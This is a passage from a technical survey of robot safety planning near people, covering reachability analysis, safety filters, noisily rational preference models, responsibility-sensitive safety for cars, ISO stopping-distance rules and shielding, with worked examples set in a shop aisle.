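# Robot safety planning under uncertainty about human preferences

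## What a robot has to assume about a person

Robot safety planning is the part of robotics and control theory that deals with getting a machine to its goal without entering a dangerous state. Near people, much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what they want. A robot in a shop can measure a shopper's position and speed, but it can't measure where she means to go or how much room she likes to keep around her. Those preferences affect her next few steps, and the robot has to choose its own movements before it sees hers.

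Suppose a robot is rolling down a narrow aisle and a shopper is coming the other way, with room to pass if each keeps to one side. The robot can carry on, slow down, hug a shelf or stop, and whether any of these is safe depends on what the shopper does. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) points out that a robot in a static environment avoids every collision by never moving. But a shopper who is reading her phone can walk into a stopped robot, so a plan to stop assumes either that she will look up or that a bump against a stationary machine does not count. The review also mentions an "agnostic" model, which assumes nothing and allows any next state, whatever the robot does. Under that model no action rules out a collision, so the robot has no safe plan to choose.

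The robot has to assume something about how the shopper will move, and the more it assumes, the less room it needs to leave her. It might assume only that she cannot move faster than a certain speed or walk through shelves. Then it must leave room for everything she could still do, and in a narrow aisle she could soon be anywhere across its width. If it also assumes that she wants the milk at the far end and will walk straight to it, it can pass close by her. But she may turn for the cereal instead, which would leave the robot little room to avoid her.

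### States, margins and filters

Engineers combine the robot's position and motion and the person's into one list of numbers, the joint state x = (x_R, x_H). The failure set F contains the joint states that count as unsafe, usually collisions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes planning flights for a small quadcopter in a room with a walking person. Its failure set contains every state in which the quadcopter is inside a square of side 0.3 metres centred on the person, at any height.

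The margin function g(x) measures how far a state is from F. Usually it is a signed distance: positive outside F, zero on its edge, negative inside. In the aisle it is the clearance between robot and shopper. (The letter varies. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, write it l and call it the target function.)

A positive margin now does not make a state safe. A drone that is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away has not hit anything yet, and Hsu and colleagues count its state as unsafe all the same. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action can look harmless when the robot takes it and still lead to a place from which failure is unavoidable. What matters, then, is the smallest margin over the whole future, if the robot does the best it can from here on:

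V(x) = max over the robot's controls of [ min over future times τ of g(x(τ)) ]

The robot can stay out of F forever from any state x where V(x) ≥ 0. These states make up the largest safe set.

With a shopper in the aisle this formula is incomplete, because x(τ) depends on her actions as well as the robot's. Somebody has to decide which of her actions to count. One option is to treat her as an opponent in a game, who makes the margin as small as she can while the robot makes it as large as it can. Other options restrict her. The restriction takes the form of a set U_H of actions she might take, and from U_H follows her reachable set, all the states she could be in after a time τ:

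R(τ) = { x_H(t+τ) : she starts at x_H(t) and every action she takes lies in U_H }

On an open floor, with only a speed limit, R(τ) is a disc that grows with τ. The more actions U_H allows, the larger the reachable set and the more floor the robot has to give up. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, found the full reachable set overly conservative for this reason, and also because a robot that uses it typically ignores whatever it sees the person do. With a model that gives each action a probability, they could aim at a smaller set:

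K_ε(τ) = { x_H(t+τ) : P(x_H(t+τ) | x_H(t)) > ε }

The designer picks the threshold ε, and the robot keeps out of K_ε only.

A safety filter overrides a moving robot's planned action when that action would take the robot out of the safe set, the states from which safety can be maintained. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a fallback policy that keeps the robot inside the safe set, a monitor that tests each action the task planner proposes, and an intervention scheme that replaces actions that fail. In the aisle, the planner might propose driving on past the shopper, and the fallback might be to brake against the shelf. Some filters switch to the fallback only at the edge of the safe set, which restricts the planner as little as possible, but the robot may jerk as control passes back and forth between the planner and the fallback. Others compute the safe action closest to the proposed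 one in every control cycle, which makes the correction smoother.

The filter is only as good as the assumption about the person behind it. If U_H grows, fewer states have V(x) ≥ 0, and the filter steps in earlier and more often. If U_H leaves out something the shopper then does, the filter may pass an action that it should have stopped. Hsu and colleagues put the behaviour of nearby agents among the conditions on which any safety guarantee depends, next to terrain and weather. They also describe two forms that a guarantee can take. A robust guarantee covers every behaviour in a stated set. A probabilistic one starts from a distribution over behaviours and promises

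P(x_k ∉ F for all times k) ≥ 1 − δ

so that collisions can happen even when the model is right, with probability up to δ. Fisac and colleagues planned with a collision threshold of 1%. They accepted some risk because a robot that avoids every position the person might conceivably occupy may hardly be able to move. Researchers in social navigation met this early on as the "freezing robot" problem, and Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that gave up on a moderately busy highway and settled for the off-ramp. One way to reduce this conservativeness, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes, is to adjust the filter's assumptions during the encounter as the robot's uncertainty about the human changes.

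### A model of what the person wants

Most attempts to assume more about the shopper than a speed limit start from what she wants. The usual tool is a reward function, which scores her situation and actions by how well they suit her. In its simplest form it is linear:

r(x_H, u_H; θ) = θᵀφ(x_H, u_H)

Here φ is a list of features of the situation, and θ is a list of reward weights that express how much the person cares about each feature. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) studied a person walking through a bookstore and used two features, distance to her goal and distance to obstacles, with θ = [1−w, w]ᵀ. The reward rises as she gets closer to her goal, with weight 1−w, and as she gets farther from obstacles, with weight w. At w = 0.1 she mostly wants to reach her goal, and at w = 0.9 she mostly wants to stay away from the shelves.

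A shopper with a low w passes close to a display to save a few steps, while one with a high w walks down the middle of the aisle, leaving the robot the least room on either side.

Nobody follows a reward function exactly, so the prediction needs some slack. The noisily rational model supplies it:

P(u_H | x_H; β, θ) = exp(β Q(x_H, u_H; θ)) / Σ_ũ exp(β Q(x_H, ũ; θ))

Q is the value of taking action u_H now and acting well afterwards. For a person who simply wants to walk to a point, Fisac and colleagues take Q to be minus the length of the next step minus the distance that then remains. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely her actions follow the reward. At β = 0 she picks among her actions at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best one. In between, the odds of one action against another depend only on the gap in value:

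P(u) / P(u′) = exp( β [Q(u) − Q(u′)] )

Suppose Q measures walking distance in metres. At β = 0.05, the lowest fixed setting that Fisac and colleagues used, a step that saves a metre is about 5% more likely than one that does not. At β = 10, their highest, it is about 22,000 times more likely, so the robot's prediction of where the person is going is almost certain.

At any finite β, the model gives some probability to every action the person can take, because an exponential is never zero. With ε = 0, the set K_ε is therefore the full reachable set again. The robot gains room only because a designer has chosen a threshold ε below which it ignores what she might do. How much room it gains depends on both β and ε.

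The robot does not know θ, so it keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each hypothesis about the shopper, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action it observes:

b_{t+1}(θ) = P(u_H | x_H; β, θ) b_t(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(u_H | x_H; β, θ′) b_t(θ′)

Suppose the robot considers a person equally likely to be "mostly after her goal" or "mostly avoiding shelves", then sees her take a step that has probability 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second. Its belief in the first rises to 0.75, and to 0.9 after another step like it. Steps that are equally likely under both hypotheses don't change its belief, and they are common in tight spaces. When obstacles block the direct path, as they did in the bookstore of Bajcsy and colleagues, a person has to walk around them whatever she prefers, so the robot learns little from her detour about whether she dislikes obstacles or just wants to get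 past.

The update also cannot give any probability to a hypothesis that is missing from the list. Bansal and colleagues considered a robot that models a person as heading for one of two goals when she is walking straight between them. However long the robot keeps updating, the probabilities it assigns to the two wrong goals still add up to one. They warn that a robot with a wrong prior or a wrong model of the person's actions may confidently plan unsafe motions.

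### Where the model comes from

The noisily rational model came to robotics from cognitive science and machine learning. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) used it to explain how people infer each other's goals. In this account, an observer assumes that the other person plans sensibly, with occasional lapses, and infers the goal from the person's movements. Sixteen people watched animations of an "alien" moving among three lettered goals and rated how likely each goal was. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.8 when it assumed a single fixed goal, and at 0.98 when it allowed the goal to change. In a second experiment, people saw a whole path and judged the alien's goal at an earlier moment. With β = 0.25, the correlation was 0.60 for a fixed goal and up to 0.95 for a changing one.

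These correlations are striking, but they concern how people interpret movement, which is weaker evidence about how people move. A robot that treats the shopper's goal as constant also uses the version that did worse.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought reward weights θ that would reproduce the routes of taxi drivers. Behaviour does not determine these weights, because many choices of θ, including all zeros, make the same route optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose, among all distributions over routes that match the average features of the observed ones, the distribution with the greatest entropy, since it adds no preference that the data do not require. This distribution has the form P(route) ∝ exp(θᵀf), where f is the sum of the features along the route.

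The preference weights came from GPS traces of 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and were tested on 7,403 other trips. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% when predicting the fastest route. Accounting for preferences therefore improved the match by about six percentage points over assuming that every driver takes the fastest route. But all 25 drivers shared one set of weights, while a robot in an aisle has to plan around the preferences of one particular shopper.

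Fisac and colleagues and Bajcsy and colleagues apply the exponential to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues had earlier objected to this form and applied the exponential to whole routes instead. If three routes to a goal are equally good and two of them share their first turn, the single-action form gives the third route a probability of one half instead of one third. On the taxi data, this reduced accuracy only slightly (77.3% of distance matched). The effect may be larger on a shop floor where every display splits the way in two, though the taxi data are not enough to tell.

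### Two uses of preferences

So far the robot has used the shopper's preferences to predict what she will do. It can also use them to work out how she would like it to behave, including how close it may come, how fast it may pass, and whether it should wait for her. These two uses are easy to confuse because "preferences" refers to both what predicts her actions and what she wants from the robot, and sometimes the same numbers represent both. Ziebart's group wanted to use one utility function both to predict drivers' behavior and to recommend routes to them. That is reasonable when the driver who reveals the preference also takes the advice.

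A shopper who brushes past shelves in an aisle has shown that she does not mind being near shelves, but she may still mind a robot brushing past her. The weight w in the bookstore model concerns obstacles. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the robot at all, so their reward function cannot express a wish about it. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the maximum-entropy method to people on foot and used the predictions to let a robot balance its time-to-goal against the disruption it caused to pedestrians. Knowing where people walk helps to predict the disruption, but not how much they mind it.

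A robot can also respect a person's wishes without using them to predict what she will do. *Safety with Agency* describes a filter for assisted racing that changes the human driver's actions as little as it can and uses no explicit model of her intentions. Mistakes about the two kinds of preference also have different consequences. A robot that is wrong about where the shopper is going may hit her, while one that is wrong about how much space she wants may pass without touching her but still behave in a way she finds unacceptable.

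### Five positions and three disagreements

Researchers have taken five main positions on what the robot may assume. Some ignore preferences and rely on a fixed bound on what a person can physically do. Others predict from a preference model and widen the prediction when the person's movements stop fitting it, typically by inferring a lower β. A third group lets the robot count on what it will learn during the encounter. The robot follows a contingency plan with one shared opening and a separate continuation for each hypothesis about the person, and it commits to a continuation at a set branching time. A fourth group calibrates predictions on observed behaviour, mainly with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's errors on held-out data into bounds that hold with a chosen probability if new data resemble the old. A fifth group sets the margin according to the person's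 own wishes.

Researchers disagree mainly about how long the robot must keep the cautious assumption, given the time-to-learn that its algorithm needs. Under this assumption, the shopper may act on any preference the robot has not ruled out. Everyone who uses preferences wants the robot to move eventually to the narrowed assumption, under which she acts on the one preference, or the few, that it has come to believe in. Researchers also disagree about who should choose a preference model's features, weights and β, and about what test shows one model to be better than another. The last question is how much any of these assumptions changes the safety margins in a cluttered space, where the shelves already restrict what the shopper can do and leave the robot few places to go.

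## Planning without a model of preferences

A robot can plan around the shopper without modeling what she wants. It still needs a set U_H of her possible actions to guard against, and engineers can define that set by one of two rules. Under the worst-case rule, U_H contains every action she is physically able to take, and the robot prepares for whichever is worst for it. The other rule divides responsibility for avoiding a collision between the robot and the shopper. The robot assumes she will do her part, such as slowing down when a crash is near, much as drivers rely on each other, so U_H is smaller.

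### The worst case

The mathematics comes from robust dynamic game theory, which *Human-AI Safety* traces to Rufus Isaacs's work of 1954. Let time run in short steps, and let f give the next joint state when the robot takes action u_R and the shopper takes action u_H. With her as the robot's opponent, limited only by U_H, the value of a state becomes:

V(x₀) = max over robot policies of min over human policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(x_t) ]

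A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Nobody can compute this directly, because it runs over infinitely many steps. But the smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is less:

min over t ≥ 0 of g(x_t) = min{ g(x₀), min over t ≥ 1 of g(x_t) }

Neither player can change g(x₀) any more, so their choices affect only the second term. Suppose both choose an action for this step and then go on playing the same game from wherever they land. The second term is then the value of the next state, and the only choices left to write out are the two for this step:

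V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(f(x, u_R, u_H)) }

This is the Isaacs equation in discrete time. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) states it for a robot under any bounded disturbance, and *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) states it for a robot and the people it interacts with.

The order of max and min matters. Suppose the robot and the shopper meet where the aisle is wide enough for two. Each must move into one half of it in the next step, and they collide if they pick the same half. With the max outside, the robot picks first and the shopper picks knowing its choice, so she can always block it and the next value is negative. With the order reversed, she would pick first and the robot could always dodge. Oh and colleagues describe the first order as an informational advantage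 for the disturbance (here, the shopper), which reacts instantly to the robot's input. Real shoppers don't have this advantage, but a plan that is safe against someone who does is also safe against them.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so engineers solve it iteratively. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which is to lay a grid over the states, set V equal to the margin function everywhere, and update V backwards in time until it stops changing. After k updates, V_k(x) is the margin that the robot can guarantee for the next k steps.

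Safety "for all time" is a demanding requirement, as a small example shows. A shopper walks straight at the robot, which can only back away. They touch when the gap d falls below half a metre, so g(d) = d − 0.5. If she can advance 1 metre a second and the robot can retreat at half that speed, the gap shrinks by half a metre a second when both move at full speed. From a gap of 3 metres, V₀ is 2.5, V₁ is 2.0, V₅ is 0 and V₆ is −0.5, so safety is guaranteed for only five seconds. A larger gap only postpones the collision, so the maximal safe set is empty. If the robot can retreat as fast as she walks and has an endless aisle behind it, the gap never has to shrink, and every state without contact is safe. A robot that is slower than the people around it therefore has no permanent guarantee of safety, unless it can go where they cannot follow or its designer does not count a person walking into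 a stationary robot as a failure.

Where the safe set isn't empty, the guarantee has no time limit. If V(x) ≥ 0, both terms inside the outer min are at least zero. The first means that there is no collision now. The second means that the robot has an action after which V is still at least zero, whatever she does. The same reasoning applies to every later state. The guarantee doesn't depend on what she wants, what the robot believes about her, or how long the encounter has lasted. It holds even if she turns from the milk to the cereal or tries to get hit. It does require that f describes the physics correctly and that every action she takes lies in U_H. Oh and colleagues treat these assumptions as part of the operating conditions for which a designer certifies the system.

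The filter's test follows directly. It lets the planner's action u_task through if

min over u_H of V(f(x, u_task, u_H)) ≥ 0

and otherwise substitutes the action with the best worst-case value. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the same rule.

The price is mostly room, and at the extreme it is the freezing robot problem. One of Hu's examples has a self-driving car meeting someone who is crossing the road and may be on foot or on a Segway. In one direction, the model limits a pedestrian to 2 metres a second and lets a rider reach 8. Until the car knows which it is facing, the worst case has to include the rider, and one second ahead it must leave free 8 metres of road on that side instead of 2. (Hu's own belief-space filter drops the rider from the bound once the car is confident enough that the person is on foot.)

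Some of the caution in working systems comes from how engineers compute the safe set. A grid with 100 points per coordinate needs 10⁸ values for a state with four coordinates and 10⁷² for one with 36. Many engineers instead use control barrier functions, safety certificates that a designer can often write by hand. But these usually cover only part of the maximal safe set, as Oh and colleagues point out, so the robot avoids some states in which it would have been safe even against the worst case. Others train neural networks to approximate V. *Modeling Latent Disturbances* describes training one network to choose actions that raise the value and another to choose disturbances that lower it. Both improve over many rounds of play.

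The proof does not carry over to a learned V. Oh and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot with 36 state coordinates and exposed it to a disturbance trained to make it fail. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time with no filter and 38% with a filter that switches to the fallback at the edge of the learned safe set. With an exact V, the switching filter would have been safe from every starting point in the true safe set, so the failures probably came from the approximation. A filter that also limits how fast the worst-case value may fall from one step to the next, and picks the action closest to the planner's within that limit, kept the robot safe in all 50 trials. It also changed the planned actions less, while the switching filter often stopped the robot from making progress. The disturbance was simulated rather than caused by a person, but the result means that a claim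 of worst-case safety for a complex robot depends on the trained network as well as the equation.

### Stopping distances in factories

Industrial robots use a much simpler relative of the worst case, speed and separation monitoring. The robot measures how far away the worker is, slows down as she comes closer, and stops before she can reach it. Contact with a robot that has already stopped is not the hazard this rule addresses, so the fallback always exists and nobody has to solve a game. The designer only needs the distance that the two of them could close before the robot is at rest. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, writes it as a sum:

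S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the worker can walk towards the robot while it reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the worker and the robot.

Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot arm that is moving towards her at 1 metre a second. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake steadily to a stop. She covers 0.64 metres in that time, and the arm covers 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 while braking, so the sum is 0.89 metres before the three allowances. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes in half the time, the sum is 0.49 metres. The robot can therefore keep working with her much closer if it slows down as she approaches.

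The current text is the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which ISO (2025) published in February. It takes over most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 and puts the separation distance in an annex that is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The only information about the worker used to calculate this distance is her speed and position. The standard can leave out her intentions partly because it applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO explicitly excludes public access from the standard's scope, so robots in the shop aisle need a different rule.

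### Following distances and the duty of care

Stopping does not guarantee safety on a road, because the cars behind may not stop. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from a car on a highway with other cars on every side. Nothing it does can ensure that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay in the parking lot. They also reject test driving as a way to prove safety. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of testing, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

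The three authors, who worked at the car-technology company Mobileye, based their alternative on tort law. A driver owes others a duty of care, and in exercising it she makes reasonable assumptions about what they will do rather than assuming the worst. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) expresses this mathematically by formalising five rules of ordinary driving, the simplest of which is not to hit the car in front. The model is meant to guarantee that the car will never cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will never be in one.

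For that rule, the worst reasonable case is that the front car brakes suddenly and hard, while the rear car is still speeding up. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. During the response time ρ the rear car accelerates by at most a_acc, and afterwards it brakes by at least a_rear. The front car brakes by at most a_front. The safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

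d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_rear) − v_f² / (2 a_front) }

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres a second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops within 25 metres, so the rear car must stay 56.5 metres behind. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it needs 40.3 metres to stop after responding, and a gap of 36.3 metres is enough.

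| Rear car brakes by at least | Front car brakes by at most | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 81.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 117 m |

If the front car's braking has no limit, the formula requires the same distance as it would behind a stationary car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow at such distances. In this example, the assumption about the other driver changes the required distance by 25 metres. Varying the assumed braking of the car itself between 4 and 6 m/s² changes it by nearly as much, and the effect of that assumption is far larger on a slippery road.

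The proper response requires that when the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must, within its response time, start braking at a rate of at least a_rear and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car in front is an induction over time, like the argument for the Isaacs equation. Before any collision, the gap must first become unsafe, and the proper response from that moment is enough to prevent the collision. This guarantee also has no time limit, as long as the front car never brakes harder than a_front and never reverses.

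RSS also scales better to many road users. The Isaacs equation requires one joint state for all of them, and the grid grows exponentially with their number. Under RSS, the car works out its proper response to each vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because only one of the two vehicles is responsible for the gap between them. If the front car also had to speed up for a vehicle approaching fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time. On roads with several lanes, RSS also defines a sideways safe distance, and a situation is dangerous only when a vehicle violates both the sideways and front-to-back distances. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies this test to driving functions that run outside the vehicle.

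When two cars approach each other head-on, the rule relies on both to brake after their response times, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. If each is travelling at 10 metres a second, with the same response time and acceleration as before and braking of 4 and 6 m/s², they need 52 metres between them. If the oncoming driver never brakes, a car that can only stop will be hit however far apart they start.

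Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers, since the numbers amount to a list of what one driver may assume about another. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for automated driving, covers part of that task. It sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that a safety model has to consider.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the formula as part of a project to validate RSS and found two kinds of problem. The first concerns the mechanics of braking. The formula compares where the cars stop, which is enough when the front car has the better brakes, as the original proof assumes. If the rear car has the better brakes, the two can collide before they stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for a second and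 then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 45 metres to stop and the front car 50, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But two seconds after the front car starts braking, the rear car has gained 4 metres on it, so they will have crashed if they started less than 4 metres apart. Koopman and colleagues add terms to the formula for this case.

Their other objection, which is harder to fix, is that no one knows a_front for the car ahead. Most cars cannot brake harder than about 1 g, but owners fit better brakes and tyres, and braking also depends on the strength of the driver's leg. The car's own a_rear drops when its brakes overheat or its tyres wear down. A designer can choose values extreme enough for every road and every car, but they write that few people would want to use a vehicle with one setting for both an icy hill and dry, flat asphalt. The last row of the table illustrates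 this, with the car following 117 metres, or almost six seconds, behind. They also write that calling a value the worst case when it only holds most of the time "simply buries the problem". They would divide driving conditions into many small domains, prove safety within each, and use probability only to judge which domain the car is in.

That keeps the proof intact, but it also means accepting that a fixed bound is partly a statistical judgement. The worst-case filter also depends on such a judgement, because somebody has to decide how fast a shopper can run.

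### Safety modulo fault

RSS requires designers to work out acceptable behaviour for each type of situation, which is laborious for lane changes and would be worse for a shop floor. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) requires less of the designer, who specifies one backup action for the robot, such as braking gently in a straight line, and a set of backup actions for the person, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering within some angle. The method allows for any action by the person as long as she can still keep herself safe, and otherwise assumes that she will choose from the backup set.

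This assumes very little about what she wants. Her reward can be anything, except that a collision is worth minus infinity. She plans for the worst of the actions she expects from the robot, which include its backup action. Inala and colleagues point out that she need not plan perfectly. If she follows the noisily rational model instead, a plan that may end in a collision still has probability zero because its value is minus infinity, however careless she is about everything else.

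The robot runs an ordinary controller with a shield around it. Before each action, the shield computes the state that the action would lead to, x′, and checks whether both parties could still come safely to a stop from there:

X₀ = {x′},  X_{t+1} = F(X_t, u_R⁰, U_H⁰)

Here u_R⁰ is the robot's backup action and U_H⁰ the person's backup set. F returns a set that contains every state the two could reach in one step. The action passes if every X_t up to a horizon k is free of collisions and both have stopped in every state in X_k. Otherwise the robot takes its backup action. Because F may also include states the two can't reach, the shield will sometimes block an action that was fine, but it won't pass one that would fail the test with exact reachable sets.

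The shield checks only her backup actions, although she is free to do other things. The proof covers her other actions by cases. If she has some course of action that is safe against everything she expects from the robot, she takes it, since the alternatives risk an infinite loss. If she has none, she takes a backup action, which the shield has already checked. The robot is then safe for all time, provided that the two start at rest. The "fault" in safety modulo fault refers to people who do not fit these assumptions. Inala and colleagues say that the term does not assign blame for accidents, and that the designer is responsible for choosing backup actions that reasonable people would take.

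They tested the method in simulated driving, on merging lanes, an intersection and a left turn across traffic. The first controller was reckless, driving straight for its goal and ignoring people. The second was more cautious, predicting that each person would move at constant velocity, and was heavily penalized for collisions. The third was the reckless controller with the shield added. Against simulated people, over 100 simulations per setting, the shielded controller never crashed and took only slightly longer than the reckless one. The cautious controller was much slower and still sometimes crashed.

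Then 18 people drove the other car with a keyboard. They were told to put safety first but try to beat the robot to the goal. The shielded controller was again much faster than the cautious planner, but this time somewhat less safe. Inala and colleagues explain that they had tuned the backup actions as aggressively as the simulated people allowed, and suggest more conservative settings fitted to data from real drivers.

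That explanation is plausible, but it also shows how much the guarantee depends on the backup set. The theorem rules out crashes with anyone who fits its assumptions, so if the software matched the theory, the people who crashed did not fit them. They may have braked too late or too gently, or they may not have cared enough about avoiding a crash. The theory assumes that people assign a crash a value of minus infinity, but a crash on a screen matters little to a player, so the trial may understate how well the method would do with real drivers. A larger backup set would cover more people, but the shield would then block more actions, and the method would lose some of its speed advantage.

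### People who will not help

A shopper absorbed in her phone will not brake for a robot she hasn't noticed. How much that matters under shared responsibility depends on the situation. A driver who doesn't know anyone is behind her still satisfies the RSS following rule, which only requires her not to brake too hard or reverse. In a head-on approach, the rule requires both sides to act. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes more generally that an RSS proof constrains all traffic participants, not just the automated car. Safety modulo fault also fails with the distracted shopper, because she will take none of the backup actions. Worst-case planning covers her, since it allows for her walking on regardless, but it treats everyone else as equally oblivious.

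Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, try to have the robot tell the two kinds of people apart. An unconcerned person, in their sense, has not noticed the robot or is unwilling to do anything about it. Over a few steps ahead, their model person minimises a cost with three parts:

(squared distance to her goal) + (squared effort) + κ θ₃ exp(−θ₄ · distance to the robot)

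The first two parts have their own weights. The coefficient κ (β in the paper, though it is unrelated to rationality) is 1 for a concerned person and 0 for an unconcerned one, who plans as if the robot were not there. The robot initially assigns probability one half to each possibility and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person moves.

The robot can learn quickly with these settings. The model assumes that the person takes the best action for her type half the time and one of 25 velocities at random the other half. An action that is best for an unconcerned person but not for a concerned one therefore has probability 0.52 if she is unconcerned and 0.02 if she is concerned. Seeing it once raises the robot's belief that she is unconcerned from 0.5 to about 0.96. The robot learns nothing if both types would do the same thing, and it may have to come fairly close to her before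 they would act differently.

In the experiment, a small wheeled robot and a person moved towards each other, each with a goal beyond the other. The robot tracked the person with a laser scanner, and its planner kept half a metre away from any grid cell where the probability of a collision reached 5%. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh report that the robot identified both types of person correctly, avoided both, and deviated 62% more from its shortest path with the unconcerned person than with the other. The index behind that figure adds up the robot's squared distance from its goal over time, so a robot that arrives late scores worse even if it takes the shortest path. They don't report the number of trials or participants, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

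The planner also assumes that the robot knows the weights in the person's cost, including how strongly a concerned person avoids the robot, so the robot only has to learn whether κ is 0 or 1. The robot therefore does have a model of the person's preferences, with one weight that may be switched off. With this model, the planner guarantees that the predicted probability of a collision stays below a threshold, rather than guaranteeing safety for every action within a bound.

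## Predicting from preferences and widening when the prediction fails

A shopper can depart from a model of her preferences in ways other than ignoring the robot. She may walk around a puddle that the robot's sensors have missed, or head for a door that isn't on its map. Fisac and colleagues expect such departures but still predict from a preference model, while the robot tracks how well the model fits her behavior. As long as the fit is good, the forecast stays narrow and the robot can pass close by. When the fit is poor, the forecast widens, in the limit to everything she can physically do.

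### Confidence in the model

The robot uses the rationality coefficient β to track how well its model predicts a person's behavior. In cognitive science, a low β means that the person chooses badly, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model describes the person poorly. For example, a person may sensibly step around spilled coffee. If the robot doesn't know about the coffee, it sees her pass up the direct route to her goal, and a low β fits her steps better than a high one.

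Suppose the shopper can take any of seven headings, measured from the straight line to her goal, and every 15° away from that line lowers Q by 1. The noisily rational model then gives these probabilities:

| Heading | Q | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.762 | 0.475 | 0.143 |
| +15° or −15° (each) | −1 | 0.103 | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| +30° or −30° (each) | −2 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.143 |
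| +45° or −45° (each) | −3 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.143 |

The robot holds a belief b(β) over the values of β and updates it after every step by Bayes' rule, just as it would a belief about θ. If the three values start out equally likely, one step straight ahead raises the belief in β = 2 to 0.55. One step at 45° raises the belief in β = 0 to 0.85. To forecast her next step, the robot averages over the belief:

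P(u_H | x_H) = Σ_β b(β) P(u_H | x_H; β, θ)

Repeating this for each later step gives a probability for every place she might be. As belief moves towards low values of β, the average flattens and the forecast spreads out.

With Bayes' rule alone, the robot's belief about β changes slowly. After ten straight steps, the shopper would have to take seven steps at 45° before β = 0 became the most probable value. Fisac and colleagues therefore allow β to change over time, mixing a little of the uniform distribution back into the belief between observations so that old evidence counts for less. If the robot mixes in 10% each time, a single 45° step after ten straight ones raises the belief in β = 0 from 4% to 61%, and the forecast probability of another such step rises from about 1% to 9%. The drawback is that the robot never reaches full confidence in its model, however predictably she walks.

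These calculations have to run in real time, and Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values of β, spaced logarithmically, were enough. If the list of possible goals is short, the robot can also infer her goal along with β by keeping a joint belief b(β, θ). A low β cannot explain the mismatch. It widens the forecast on both sides of her path, even though she will go around the coffee on only one side. Fisac and colleagues suggest that the robot could also re-estimate θ when its confidence falls.

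### From a forecast to a certificate

A real quadcopter strays from its plan, so a safe flight requires more than a forecast of the person. The planner treats the quadcopter as a point that can change velocity instantly, up to 0.25 metres a second in each direction. But a real one has to tilt before it moves, and wind may push it off course. Fisac and colleagues handle this error with worst-case analysis, using an earlier method called FaSTrack. Before the flight, FaSTrack computes a controller and a box E around the planned point. The controller is guaranteed to keep the quadcopter inside the box as long as the wind stays within its assumed bound.

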